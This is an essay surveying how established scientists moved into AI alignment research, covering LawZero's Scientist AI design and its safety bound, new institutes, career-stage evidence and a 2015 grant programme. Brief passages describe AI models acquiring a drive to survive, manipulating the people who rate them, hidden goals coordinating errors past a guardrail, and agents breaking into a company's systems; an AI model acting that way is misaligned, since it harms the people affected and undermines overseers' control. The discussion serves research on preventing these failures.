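A company can also take away a scientist's institutional home. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who had helped recruit Aaronson. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that July.

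The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research and that safety had come second to products.

A recruit who loses their team can lose the people who made the job worth taking. Aaronson could go back to his professorship in Texas, but someone who had given one up to join would have been in a much worse position. A four-year plan inside a company is also less secure than a four-year grant, because managers can reassign the computing power they promised.

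The research suffered less than the team did. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* reports that Leike joined the rival company later that month to work on much the same problems, including how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to check. OpenAI also kept doing alignment research, and published work on deliberative alignment seven months after the team ended. Researchers can continue a programme at another company as long as several companies want to employ them.

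### Yoshua Bengio and LawZero

Yoshua Bengio already had a university position when he turned to alignment. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks, and he founded Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists him as Mila's scientific adviser and a full professor at the University of Montreal. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit with more than a dozen researchers and roughly $30 million from donors.

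Bengio already had a salary, students and colleagues before LawZero. LawZero gave him staff to work on a single design, *Scientist AI*, that companies have little commercial reason to build. The design rules out rewarding a model for the results of its actions, which companies do to train agents that book flights or write software.

The fullest technical account so far is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), which traces much of the danger from AI to goals that nobody specified. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives, such as the wish to survive. Training on people's ratings then rewards it for influencing the people who rate it. But a system can predict what a liar will do without lying itself, so Bengio and colleagues want to build one that only predicts.

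The first step is to change what the system learns from. Most text records claims that may be false. Scientist AI would store such text as "this source said X" and leave open whether X is true. Only direct measurements, proofs and the like would count as facts.

Suppose a shop says that a remedy works. Before reading this, the system gives the remedy a 10% chance of working. If 90% of shops praise remedies that work and 80% praise remedies that don't, the chance after reading the claim is

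(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.09/0.81 ≈ 11%.

The praise is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a trial then has a good result, which would happen 80% of the time if the remedy works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the remedy works rises to about 67%. A model that only imitated shops would have recommended it from the start.

A neural network called the Predictor would learn to estimate such probabilities for any statement, given all the data. It could answer directly or use a second component, the Explainer, which suggests relevant intermediate statements. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose the steps of a proof, and the Predictor would estimate how likely each step is to be true. People could then read the steps to see what supports the answer.

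The Predictor would also act as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, it compares the odds of a specified harm if it answers with the odds if it stays silent. If the logarithm of the odds rises by more than a threshold α, it withholds the answer. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% with silence and 3% with the answer. The rise is

ln(0.03/0.97) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 1.12,

so a system with α = 1 would say nothing.

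The most important training rule is that developers may never reward the Predictor for what happens after its answers are released. They may not even choose between two versions by checking whose predictions turned out better after release. A forecaster judged that way could learn to make its forecasts come true. Developers may add what happened to a later version's data as an ordinary observation, but the current version gains nothing from it.

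### The safety bound and its assumptions

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one likely to cause a serious harm even behind the guardrail:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

To define *R*, they group all possible Predictors by training score. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, before training favours some over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at every level of accuracy, and training makes the dangerous ones up to a thousand times as common, the probability is at most one in a million.

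Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a large harm would need many mistakes that fit together. If the guardrail checks each stage of a 20-stage plot, the plot succeeds only if the Predictor underestimates the danger 20 times. If it did so by accident one time in ten, and the accidents were independent, the chance of 20 in a row would be 1 in 10²⁰. People worry, however, that a hidden goal could link the mistakes. Bengio and colleagues reply that Predictors with such a goal are very rare, and that training gives no signal that would lead towards them.

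The result therefore depends mainly on *C*. Training a neural network regularly finds things that a random search never would. If the kind of reasoning that makes a Predictor accurate also tends to produce goals, training could make dangerous Predictors vastly more common without anyone rewarding harm. If *C* is raised to a billion in the example, the bound becomes 1, which rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because harmful consequences never enter the training signal, but the theorem assumes a limit on *C* and does not derive one for a real network.

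The bound also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or several Predictors working together. It doesn't show that an agent built around the Predictor would be safe. The guarantee covers only what the data can reveal, so even a perfect Predictor would miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues specify what a method for sorting claims from facts must achieve, but they don't give a finished algorithm.

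As of July 2026, LawZero had a detailed design and a theorem from which critics can identify the assumption to attack, but it had not demonstrated that a Scientist AI would be useful. That is respectable progress for a new organisation in about a year. Assistance games took nine years to go from a definition to a convincing demonstration, and Scientist AI may be harder to build.

LawZero gave Bengio colleagues. Ten of the paper's 16 authors, including Bengio, list it as an affiliation, and three of those ten also list Mila. Four others are from Arb Research, and the last two are from Berkeley and Oxford. But Bengio could have attracted able collaborators almost anywhere, so his case can't show what a new non-profit would do for a less famous scientist.

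His reports and advocacy should be counted separately from his research. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks that a large group of experts writes for governments. It may well have influenced more people than the theorem will, but its purpose is to summarise other people's research.

### Jacob Tsimerman's institute

Jacob Tsimerman has announced two institutional homes for his alignment work. In July 2026 he chose OpenAI because he thought the best place to work on AI safety was inside a company that builds the models. BetaKit reported that one machine-learning professor compared the move to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. About six weeks later, Tsimerman announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which is not part of any company.

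His current tie to OpenAI is unclear. *AI Skeptics* (mathbabe, 2026), a blog post, described him in late August as leaving his professorship to join the company's safety team. BetaKit had also written that he was leaving the University of Toronto. But *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he took leave from Toronto for the OpenAI job, which would mean he can go back. Neither Hemmadi nor *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (Be Giant, 2026) says whether he will keep working at OpenAI while serving as the institute's scientific director.

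The institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with people who develop the most advanced models. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is providing an initial $10 million, the same amount Colbourn wanted to pay two fellows for a year. With 30 visitors per semester, that is about $333,000 per visitor if it funds one semester, or about $83,000 if it funds four, before the institute pays for staff or a building.

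The institute is modeled on a university mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. Tsimerman says the first job is to teach newcomers the existing theories quickly, a more modest view than Colbourn's belief that there was little to learn. Tsimerman also told Be Giant he would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem first. The institute will publish lecture notes and blog posts when peer review would be too slow, so citation databases will miss some of whatever the visitors produce.

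The research agenda is still broad. Hemmadi describes a search for reusable methods of quantifying AI risks. Tsimerman has also talked of extracting what a neural network has learned from the "pile of numbers" inside it. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he proposes studying how groups of AI agents behave and proving that they won't act in unintended ways. These are real problems in alignment, but none yet has a specific question matched to a specific theorem, as Murfet had when he took up Watanabe's theory.

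Tsimerman has applied methods from one subject to another before. He told Quanta Magazine that the "golden goose" is expertise from one area that is useful in another where nobody has applied it yet, and he used methods from his work on the André–Oort conjecture to help prove Griffiths' conjecture in a different part of geometry. Both areas were pure mathematics, though, with exact definitions and agreed standards of proof. There is no agreed definition of a safe AI system, so he and his visitors may have to spend much of their time deciding what to prove.

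Tsimerman has also stopped taking graduate students, because he expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years and doesn't want to prepare people for careers that may vanish. The institute's visitors will instead be professors, who will know more than students, but most will have to return to their departments. A semester was about as long as Aaronson needed for the watermark, but far less time than Murfet needed to change subject.

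The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute has already tried a similar but shorter programme. Its *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* ran for six weeks in November and December 2025 for mathematicians who wanted to contribute to AI safety. The participants' publications since then could be a starting point for finding out whether such visits change what people work on.

The new institute is independent of AI companies, but its funding may still depend on them. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding, put at $40 billion a year, depended on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Coefficient also funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. If the value of AI companies falls sharply, the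 people who check on them could lose their funding at the same time. Anthropic has since gone public, so part of the wait is over, but the funding is still exposed to changes in the share price.

Tsimerman's public work on AI has so far been about the risks and the case for studying them. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all of humanity. Tsimerman (2026) made the case for mathematics in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, published in Time magazine on 30 November. The institute has not yet begun its first full semester, and its research output is unknown. The earliest useful evidence will be whether the first visitors keep working on alignment after they go home in 2027 or return to their previous problems.

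## The stage of career at which the scientist moved

Jacob Tsimerman took up alignment at 38, and Geoffrey Hinton was 75 when he left Google to warn the public about AI. "Career stage" covers at least four differences between two such people, and some may increase research output while others reduce it.

Age may slow a scientist who has to learn new tools, though an older scientist has also seen more methods succeed and fail. Tenure should make a risky move easier, because a professor keeps the salary if the work comes to nothing, but it also removes a reason to hurry. Younger scientists have more years left for slow projects such as assistance games, which would be a poor choice for someone who plans to stop working in five years. Fame brings interviews, committees and requests from governments, which take time away from research, but it also attracts money and collaborators.

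A typical professor of 60 has more security, more public duties and less time than a researcher of 35. A simple comparison of old and young recruits therefore mixes the effects of age, security, public duties and time.

### Changing topic early and late

Some evidence from physics suggests that changing topics goes better later in a career. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018) studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They linked each physicist's papers that shared a reference, treated the resulting clusters as topics, and measured how often consecutive papers were on different topics. The most productive tenth of physicists switched less than average during the first dozen years of their careers and more than average after that. But the tenth with the most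 citations per paper switched less than average at every stage.

Switching may not be what made the older physicists productive. A professor with a large group often publishes on several topics at once, and each move between topics counts as a switch, so a large group could explain both the papers and the switching. Scientists whose past papers did well are also less likely to change area in their next paper, according to *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023), so a raw comparison of switchers with non-switchers partly compares weaker scientists with stronger ones.

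Moving into alignment also differs from switching topics frequently. *Become a better you* (2021) distinguishes how often scientists switch topics from how much their research direction changes between the earlier and later parts of their careers. A physicist who alternates between two topics for 30 years switches often with little overall change in direction, while one who leaves cosmology for machine learning and stays there makes a large change with a single switch.

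Moving to a distant discipline is a disadvantage even before a research career begins. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* covers 171,347 applications for doctoral places at one large American university. Applicants who changed discipline were admitted at a rate 1.3 percentage points lower than those who stayed in theirs. Weaker grades and other differences explained part of the gap. With those held equal, an average-sized change lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%, about as much as a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. Students who changed discipline and enrolled also tended to take longer to graduate, and they had no more publications or citations than the others. A recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admission penalty, though by the study's main measure this could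 be chance.

Hill and colleagues found that the pivot penalty gets about 1.6% steeper with each year of a career. This need not contradict the result from physics, because Hill and colleagues measured how well a single paper does when it is far from its author's earlier work, while the physicists' late advantage was in the number of papers. An older scientist who changes topic may well publish more papers that each attract fewer citations, and Zeng and colleagues found both effects. The study of applicants shows that a penalty already exists at the start of a career, but we can't tell from it whether that penalty is smaller than a professor's, because rejected applications and low citation counts have no common scale.

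### Originality and age

Research on whether scientists become less original with age mostly relies on the *disruption index*. If *n*₁ later papers cite a work but none of its sources, *n*₂ cite both, and *n*₃ cite only the sources, then

disruption = (*n*₁ − *n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃).

If 30 later papers cite only the new work, 10 cite both the new work and its sources, and 60 cite only the sources, the index is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2. A work scores highly when later researchers cite it and stop citing its sources.

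Cui and colleagues (2026) applied the index to the careers of 12.5 million scientists. As scientists aged, they combined existing ideas in more novel ways but wrote fewer disruptive papers. Their references also grew older, by about a month with each year of their careers, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*. Over 30 years, that adds up to about two and a half years. This hardly matters in algebra, but a large part of the literature on language models is newer than that.

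*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that creativity can't be inferred from these figures. It calls any definite conclusion about age speculative, and disputes the assumption that citing recent papers is better in itself. Murfet's contribution to alignment is an example in the critique's favour, since he took a theory that Watanabe had developed over two decades and applied it to new networks.

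Averages across all scientists may also be a poor guide to those who change field. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) followed 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. At every career stage, those who explored new fields most were more likely than specialists to write disruptive papers, though they published fewer papers a year. Yang (2025), in *Unraveling topic switching and innovation in science*, studied 1.4 million scientists. According to a literature survey, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), the main result was that a one standard deviation increase in topic switching was associated with papers being 39% more likely to be disruptive. A professor willing to take up alignment is probably more of an explorer than the average colleague of the same age. If so, originality should fall less with age among recruits than among scientists in general, and a funder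 who counts papers will undervalue these recruits.

Machine learning is a closer comparison, because its researchers lived through a sudden change in which skills were useful. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 people who had published at either of two leading conferences in the decade before 2013, when deep learning began to displace older statistical methods. By then they had been publishing for more than ten years on average. For each year, Bao and colleagues scored how similar a person's new papers were to their earlier ones, from 0 to 100.

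After 2013, researchers who scored ten points higher published about 0.28 more papers a year, but their citation rank was about 1.8 percentile points lower. People who had recently published the most changed the least. But Bao and colleagues found no strong evidence that output or citations fell with age, and output rose. Their results suggest that success with the old methods held people back more than age did.

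The effect on citations is less certain than the effect on output. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar scientists, those who had stuck to their earlier work had a citation rank only about one percentile point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Deep learning also offered people who changed direction a huge and growing audience, whereas someone who moved into alignment in 2016 joined a much smaller field.

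### Tenure and prizes

Academics usually gain job security as they get older, but they get tenure at different ages, so the effects of security and age can be separated. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 American academics for five years before and five years after tenure. On average, output rose steeply until about the year before tenure and then levelled off. This happened whether tenure came six or fourteen years after the doctorate, so the change followed tenure rather than age.

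After tenure, output stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology but fell in mathematics. Highly cited papers became rarer in most fields. Some of that decline may be a selection effect, because universities give tenure to people whose recent work has gone unusually well, and their luck is unlikely to continue.

About two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, but almost all of them also kept at least one old one. Aaronson likewise reserved 30% of his time for quantum computing. Larry Abbott, who moved from physics to neuroscience, says in Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot* that tenure gives scientists the security to risk changing topics. The figures support the idea that tenured scientists are willing to do this, but they are no reason to expect better papers.

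A major prize can free people in a similar way. NBER's *Prizes and Productivity* summarises research by George Borjas and Kirk Doran on winners of the Fields Medal, who published less after winning and were more likely to work on topics unrelated to their earlier research. Borjas and Doran attribute about half of the fall in output to this change of topics, since learning an unfamiliar field takes time. Old age can't explain the fall, because the medal goes to mathematicians of about 40 or younger. Medallists are therefore already inclined to change topics, which favoured Colbourn's plan to invite them, though he did not claim this. But they also publish less while they learn a new field, and a one-year fellowship would mostly have covered that period.

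Funders might still prefer people with strong records. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024) tracked 320,564 scientists who had been publishing for at least 25 years. Half of the top performers stayed at the top as their careers went on, and 1% or fewer moved between the extremes. But most of these scientists presumably stayed in their own fields, and in machine learning the most prolific people were the slowest to change.

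### Geoffrey Hinton

Unlike the other seven, Hinton took up alignment as a public cause and not as a research subject. He left Google in May 2023, and Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported that he regretted his life's work because it can be hard to stop people from using AI for bad ends. In a later interview for the University of Edinburgh, where he had started out in 1972, he said he had turned to the media because many people were dismissing the threat to human existence as science fiction, and he thought they were deeply wrong.

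In an interview with Zhao (2025), he said that at 77 he no longer saw further research as his mission. "I'm a bit old for that," he said. He described his task as warning people about the risks, especially the risk that an AI smarter than people will not need them. He also said he had always planned to retire. His earlier research had a different aim, which was to understand how the brain learns, and he thinks he more or less failed at it.

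Hinton seems to have published no technical research on alignment since leaving Google. The closest he has come is a proposal he made at a conference in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he said that people should not try to dominate a more intelligent AI, and that companies should instead give their models "maternal instincts" so that the models protect people as a mother protects a baby. This proposal describes a goal, since a model that reliably cared about people would already be aligned. The difficulty is training such a model and distinguishing it from one that has learned to seem caring.

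Hinton has produced almost no research since he moved in 2023. He supervised the doctorate of Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, but that was long before the move. His advocacy may have done more good than any paper he could have written. As a Nobel laureate who helped invent the technology, he can get a hearing that few other researchers can, whereas many younger people can run experiments.

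Hinton blames his age, but he was also retired, had no research group working on alignment and had decided to spend his time on something else. Any one of these would be enough to explain the lack of papers. His case is therefore weak evidence of what a 75-year-old with a laboratory and an idea could do.

### Adam Shai and Paul Riechers

Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, the founders of Simplex, moved early in their careers, Shai from neuroscience and Riechers from physics. Both had done research after their doctorates, but neither was a professor, so they do not meet the definition of a senior scientist and serve only as a comparison. They did not have the security of tenure, and they had few public duties to distract them.

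Their best-known result, in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), concerns what a network must track to predict well. Suppose a hidden machine has three states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state 80% of the time, or moves to either of the others 10% of the time each. It then prints a letter, which matches the new state 80% of the time and is each of the other two letters 10% of the time. Someone who sees only the letters can never be sure of the state, but can work out how likely each state is.

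At first all three states are equally likely. If the machine prints "A", the probabilities become 80% for state A and 10% for each of the others. To allow for the machine's next move, the observer adjusts them to 66%, 17% and 17%. If the next letter is "B", the observer multiplies these by 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives about 30%, 62% and 8%. Such a set of probabilities is called a *belief state*.

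Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, so every string of letters leads to some point. For certain machines, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The physics that Shai and Riechers drew on lets researchers predict this pattern from the machine alone, before training a network.

They and their colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next symbol from machines of this kind. The training data never included the machines' states. They then recorded the network's activations at every position in every input and looked for a linear map, like the probes Gurnee and Tegmark used, from the activations to the correct belief states. For one three-state machine, a two-dimensional slice of the activations closely matched the predicted fractal.

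A probe can sometimes impose a pattern that the network does not have, as Gurnee and Tegmark worried about their map of the world. But a fractal is hard to produce with a linear map, which can only stretch, rotate and flatten what is already there. The match to the predicted geometry also correlated with better predictions, as one would expect if the network was using the belief states.

The theory is attractive for interpretability because it predicts what to look for in a model, whereas researchers who probe for truth or location have to guess that the model represents such a thing and then check. But the experiment worked because its designers had built the hidden machine themselves. Nobody knows what machine, if any, generates ordinary English text, so the theory is much harder to apply to a commercial chatbot.

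Like Russell and Murfet, Riechers had a method from earlier work that could answer a question about neural networks. It was the kind of tool that makes physicists attractive recruits, and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued for recruiting them. Riechers's youth does not explain the result, since a professor with the same method could have done the same experiment. But an early-career researcher may find it easier to give up everything else to build an organisation around it.

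### The ages of the eight recruits

The ages below come from published birth years, apart from Hinton's, and some may be off by a year. Murfet's birth year does not seem to be public.

| Scientist | Move into alignment | Age | Who shared the work | Main research so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Tsimerman | OpenAI, 2026 | 38 | Visiting professors, from 2027 | None yet |
| Scott Aaronson | OpenAI, 2022 | 41 | Few people at first, later a Texas group | Watermark for AI text |
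| Max Tegmark | MIT laboratory, 2016 | 49 | Students and collaborators | Studies of maps, truth and oversight |
| Boaz Barak | OpenAI, by 2024 | 50 | 14 co-authors | Deliberative alignment |
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley centre, 2016 | 54 | Students and fellow professors | Assistance games |
| Yoshua Bengio | LawZero, 2025 | 61 | LawZero's researchers | Scientist AI design and safety bound |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google, 2023 | 75 | Nobody | None |
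| Daniel Murfet | Work on neural networks, 2020 | Unknown | Melbourne colleagues, then Timaeus | Singular learning theory for neural networks |

Only Hinton's row suggests that older recruits produce less, and he had decided to stop doing research. There is no visible trend among those who moved between the ages of 41 and 61. Russell moved at 54 and Aaronson at 41, yet Russell produced research more central to alignment, and Bengio was older still when he launched LawZero. Tsimerman, the youngest, has no results because he has barely started.

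Bengio and Hinton shared the Turing Award, and both spend much of their time warning governments and the public, but Bengio also has a research programme. Heavy public duties therefore don't rule out research. Bengio was 61 when he launched LawZero, whereas Hinton was 75 when he left Google. This comparison can't show whether the age gap mattered, because Bengio also had a university post, an institute and a staff of researchers, and the two men had different intentions.

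Tegmark probably kept producing research while he campaigned because his students and collaborators did most of the daily work. His interviews therefore did not take time from experiments. Aaronson had far less help at OpenAI, and the same interviews would have taken more time from his research. Public demands probably reduce research output most for scientists who have to do the work themselves.

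Older scientists are also more likely to have such a group, which could hide a real effect of age. If learning new tools does get harder at 60, a professor whose students already know them may not need to learn them. To measure the effect of age separately, one would need older recruits who worked alone, or younger ones who gave up research to campaign. Of the eight, only Hinton fits either description.

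Younger scientists have more years left to work, but the value of those years depends on how fast AI develops. If AI overtakes alignment researchers as soon as Tsimerman expects it to overtake mathematicians, a recruit of 38 will have little more useful working time than one of 61. In that case, the scientist who arrives with a usable method and people to apply it will have the advantage at either age.

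## Programmes that funded many established researchers at once

Scientists who tried alignment and went back to their old subjects are mostly missing from the record. But funders that support many researchers at once usually publish the names of everyone they paid, so readers can count the people who produced little or left as well as those who succeeded. The lists omit rejected applicants.

### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

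The oldest such list comes from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Tegmark helped to found. It held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, after which Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute set aside $6 million for a first competition, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, and 37 won grants. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the total awarded at $7.1 million, although the sums it lists add up to about $6.7 million. The institute's page on the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million.

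Of the 37 grants, 32 went to research projects. These ran for up to three years from September 2015. The median project grant was about $130,000, and the largest, Russell's, was $342,727. The other five grants went to a policy centre at Oxford, which received $1.5 million, and to conferences and teaching.

The competition covered much more than alignment. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) allowed almost any project that would make AI "more robust and/or beneficial", including work in law and economics. Heather Roff, for instance, studied human control of autonomous weapons, and Michael Webb studied how to tax an automated economy. The institute did not require applicants to have published on the subject before, because it wanted to draw people into areas new to them.

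The grants were small for that purpose. Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy said it would expect one graduate student to cost. A professor with five students would have needed other money for at least four of them, and most other grants would have tied those students to other subjects.

Part of the reason was that the institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). A full application could include 15 pages of research description, so several applicants wondered whether it was worth the trouble. Some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were partly to blame, and that this may be why the winning projects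 included so little deep learning, the approach behind today's language models.

The institute also had to pay for longer projects through a series of one-year grants, because of how its own funding was arranged. This made it harder for recipients to plan their work, hire people and get approval from their universities.

### Nine established recipients

Thirteen people won project grants of at least $200,000, and nine of them had already been professors for at least five years. One can follow these nine to see what became of the senior scientists. This leaves out some established researchers with smaller grants, such as Bart Selman of Cornell, but his $24,950 could hardly have changed the direction of a laboratory.

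A three-year grant that began in September 2015 ended in 2018, so the two-year and five-year checks fall in 2020 and 2023.

| Recipient | University in 2015 | Grant | Project | Alignment work after the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | $342,727 | Learning what people value | Yes, in 2020 and 2023 |
| Francesca Rossi | Padova | $275,000 | Ethical principles in group decisions | AI ethics and governance; alignment research unclear |
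| Vincent Conitzer | Duke | $200,000 | Moral judgement in AI systems | Yes, by 2024 |
| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State | $200,000 | Recognising unfamiliar situations | Unclear after 2018 |
| Manuela Veloso | Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | Robots that explain their actions | One related paper in 2025, among varied work |
| David Parkes | Harvard | $200,000 | Incentives for groups of AI systems | Not established |
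| André Platzer | Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | Proofs that AI-controlled machines are safe | Not established |
| Daniel Weld | Washington | $200,000 | Planning programs that avoid harm | Not established |
| Michael Wellman | Michigan | $200,000 | AI risks to financial markets | Not established |

Russell is the clearest case. He reported that students at his Berkeley centre published 32 papers in the year to April 2023, and that four students finished doctorates. But he was worried about the goals of machines before the competition opened, and he soon had much larger grants, so his persistence can't be credited to this grant. Conitzer also stayed involved in the subject. In 2024 he and Russell wrote a paper with others on how to combine conflicting human feedback when training AI.

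Rossi moved to IBM. IBM Research's *Francesca Rossi* lists her work on AI ethics and governance with the European Commission, the OECD and others, and a 2023 conference on AI, ethics and society that she chaired. This is close to the subject of her grant, but advising governments on ethics is different from research on making AI systems do what people intend. She stayed in "AI safety" if the term covers both, but deciding whether she did alignment research would require looking at her papers one by one.

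Veloso now leads AI research at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Her 2025 papers listed in ML Anthology's *Veloso, Manuela* include work on robot hands, keeping users' data private, and explaining reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The reward model work bears directly on alignment and, like her 2015 project, concerns explanations. A researcher who writes an occasional relevant paper is hard to classify in a yes-or-no count.

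Public evidence shows that at least two of these nine were working on alignment five years or more after the money ended, and the true number could be several higher. The others have publication lists, but titles alone don't show which papers belong to alignment. Platzer's proofs about aircraft software and Wellman's models of trading algorithms could each count under a loose definition of alignment but not under a strict one. Papers from before about 2020 are especially hard to classify because technical authors rarely discussed extreme risks from AI then, even when their results were relevant.

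Seniority also did not predict which grant recipients later mattered most to the field. Paul Christiano, who did not yet hold a senior position, received $50,000 to study AI systems that act as a human overseer would have wanted. He went on to help develop training from human feedback, but he was already committed to alignment, so his success, like Russell's, cannot be credited to the grant.

### What one grant produced

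Dietterich's project shows what a senior researcher could do with $200,000. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) explains its central problem, which is that a program that learns to recognise a thousand kinds of object tends to treat everything it sees as one of the thousand. A self-driving car that encounters something new may therefore be confidently wrong about what is in the road.

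Dietterich's team first tested a common type of classifier on objects from classes missing from its training data. The more data they gave it about the familiar classes, the more confidently it assigned the unfamiliar objects to one of them.

Their solution gives every object an anomaly score for how unusual it looks, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The hard part is choosing a threshold that catches, say, 99% of unfamiliar objects without labelled examples of them. The team set it using a large unlabelled sample from the real world and an estimate of the share of unfamiliar objects in that sample.

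Suppose a car company collects 10,000 objects from roads and estimates that 10% are unfamiliar, leaving 9,000 familiar ones. The company knows from its labelled data that 12% of familiar objects score above a certain threshold, so about 0.12 × 9,000 = 1,080 of those in the sample should do so. If 2,070 objects in the sample actually score above it, the remaining 990 must be unfamiliar. The threshold therefore catches 990 of the 1,000 unfamiliar objects, or 99%, with 1,080 false alarms. If the company has overestimated the share of unfamiliar objects, the method gives a more cautious threshold, which still catches at least as many of them as guaranteed.

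The team presented this result at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, near the end of the three years. The method was the first with a theoretical guarantee for this problem, but the guarantee holds only if the sample represents what the car will meet later. Dietterich planned to extend the method from recognising objects to controlling a robot or car, which could ask for help when its plans led somewhere unfamiliar.

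The team spent a few months of the first year rebuilding its collection of test data for anomaly detection, partly because reviewers had criticised an earlier draft of a journal article. It would probably have revised the article without a safety grant. But the rebuilt tests also helped the team choose the anomaly detector for its later safety work, so the rebuilding could be called old research or preparation for new research.

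### Relabelling

*Relabelling* means describing research that a scientist would have done anyway in a new funder's terms. It is hard for the funder to notice because the scientist is competent, the papers appear on time and the annual reports mention safety. However, the grant adds no alignment research beyond what would have been done without it.

Eighteen months into the 2015 programme, Open Philanthropy reported that it had become somewhat more concerned about proposals that nominally dealt with safety but in practice continued other work, without trying to find or solve open problems in controlling AI. It didn't name projects because it wanted to avoid damaging anyone's reputation, so outsiders can't check how common the problem was.

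Open Philanthropy gave verdicts on groups of projects, though it had not examined them in depth and placed little confidence in its own judgements. Its programme officer thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. It thought at least some of the six policy projects would probably have gone ahead anyway, and that eight projects by people already in the effective altruism movement might have too. Two more grants went to training programmes that it later funded directly. If these groups don't overlap, they cover 29 of the 37 grants and leave eight without a verdict.

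The project summaries show how hard it is to recognise relabelling from a proposal. In the institute's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Platzer proposed to extend KeYmaera, a program he had already built to prove that computer-controlled machines are safe. He had used it to check a system that prevents aircraft collisions, and now wanted to make such proofs easier for machines run by AI. Veloso planned to have her laboratory's existing mobile robots explain their actions.

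Russell also extended a tool he had invented, and his extension became the theory of assistance games. Someone who arrives with a usable method will naturally propose to use it, though a sceptic could call both projects relabelled earlier work. The institute asked each finalist how the project fitted into their present research. The answers would show how close the project was to earlier work, but not whether the applicant would have asked the same question without the money.

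Pivot size has the same limitation. If the papers from a grant cite the same journals as the author's earlier papers, the author may have relabelled old work or found a new use for it. A better sign of a grant's success is whether alignment researchers use the result. By that standard, a grant for a proof tool succeeded if somebody later applied the tool to a neural network, but not if its only users are still aircraft engineers, however good it is for aviation.

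The institute used its rules to try to prevent relabelling. It wanted to fund research that would otherwise go undone because it was speculative or too far from the mainstream. It told applicants that a proposal suited to the US National Science Foundation or a company would generally be a poor candidate. The rule is sensible, but it depends on reviewers knowing what other funders would support, and applicants have an incentive to stress the speculative parts of their proposals.

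Open Philanthropy replied differently. Before the projects began, it thought it fairly likely that some would have found money elsewhere, and did not regard that as a major concern. It also hoped the competition would make the subject respectable and keep talented applicants interested. There is some evidence that it did. The programme supported a workshop on reliable machine learning at a major conference in 2016. The National Science Foundation also put similar language into one of its calls for proposals after the institute's open letter helped prompt one of its officials to contact Russell. If respectability was the aim, even a relabelled project might have helped, since a well-known professor would be seen to work on safety, but it would not have helped a funder that wanted new results.

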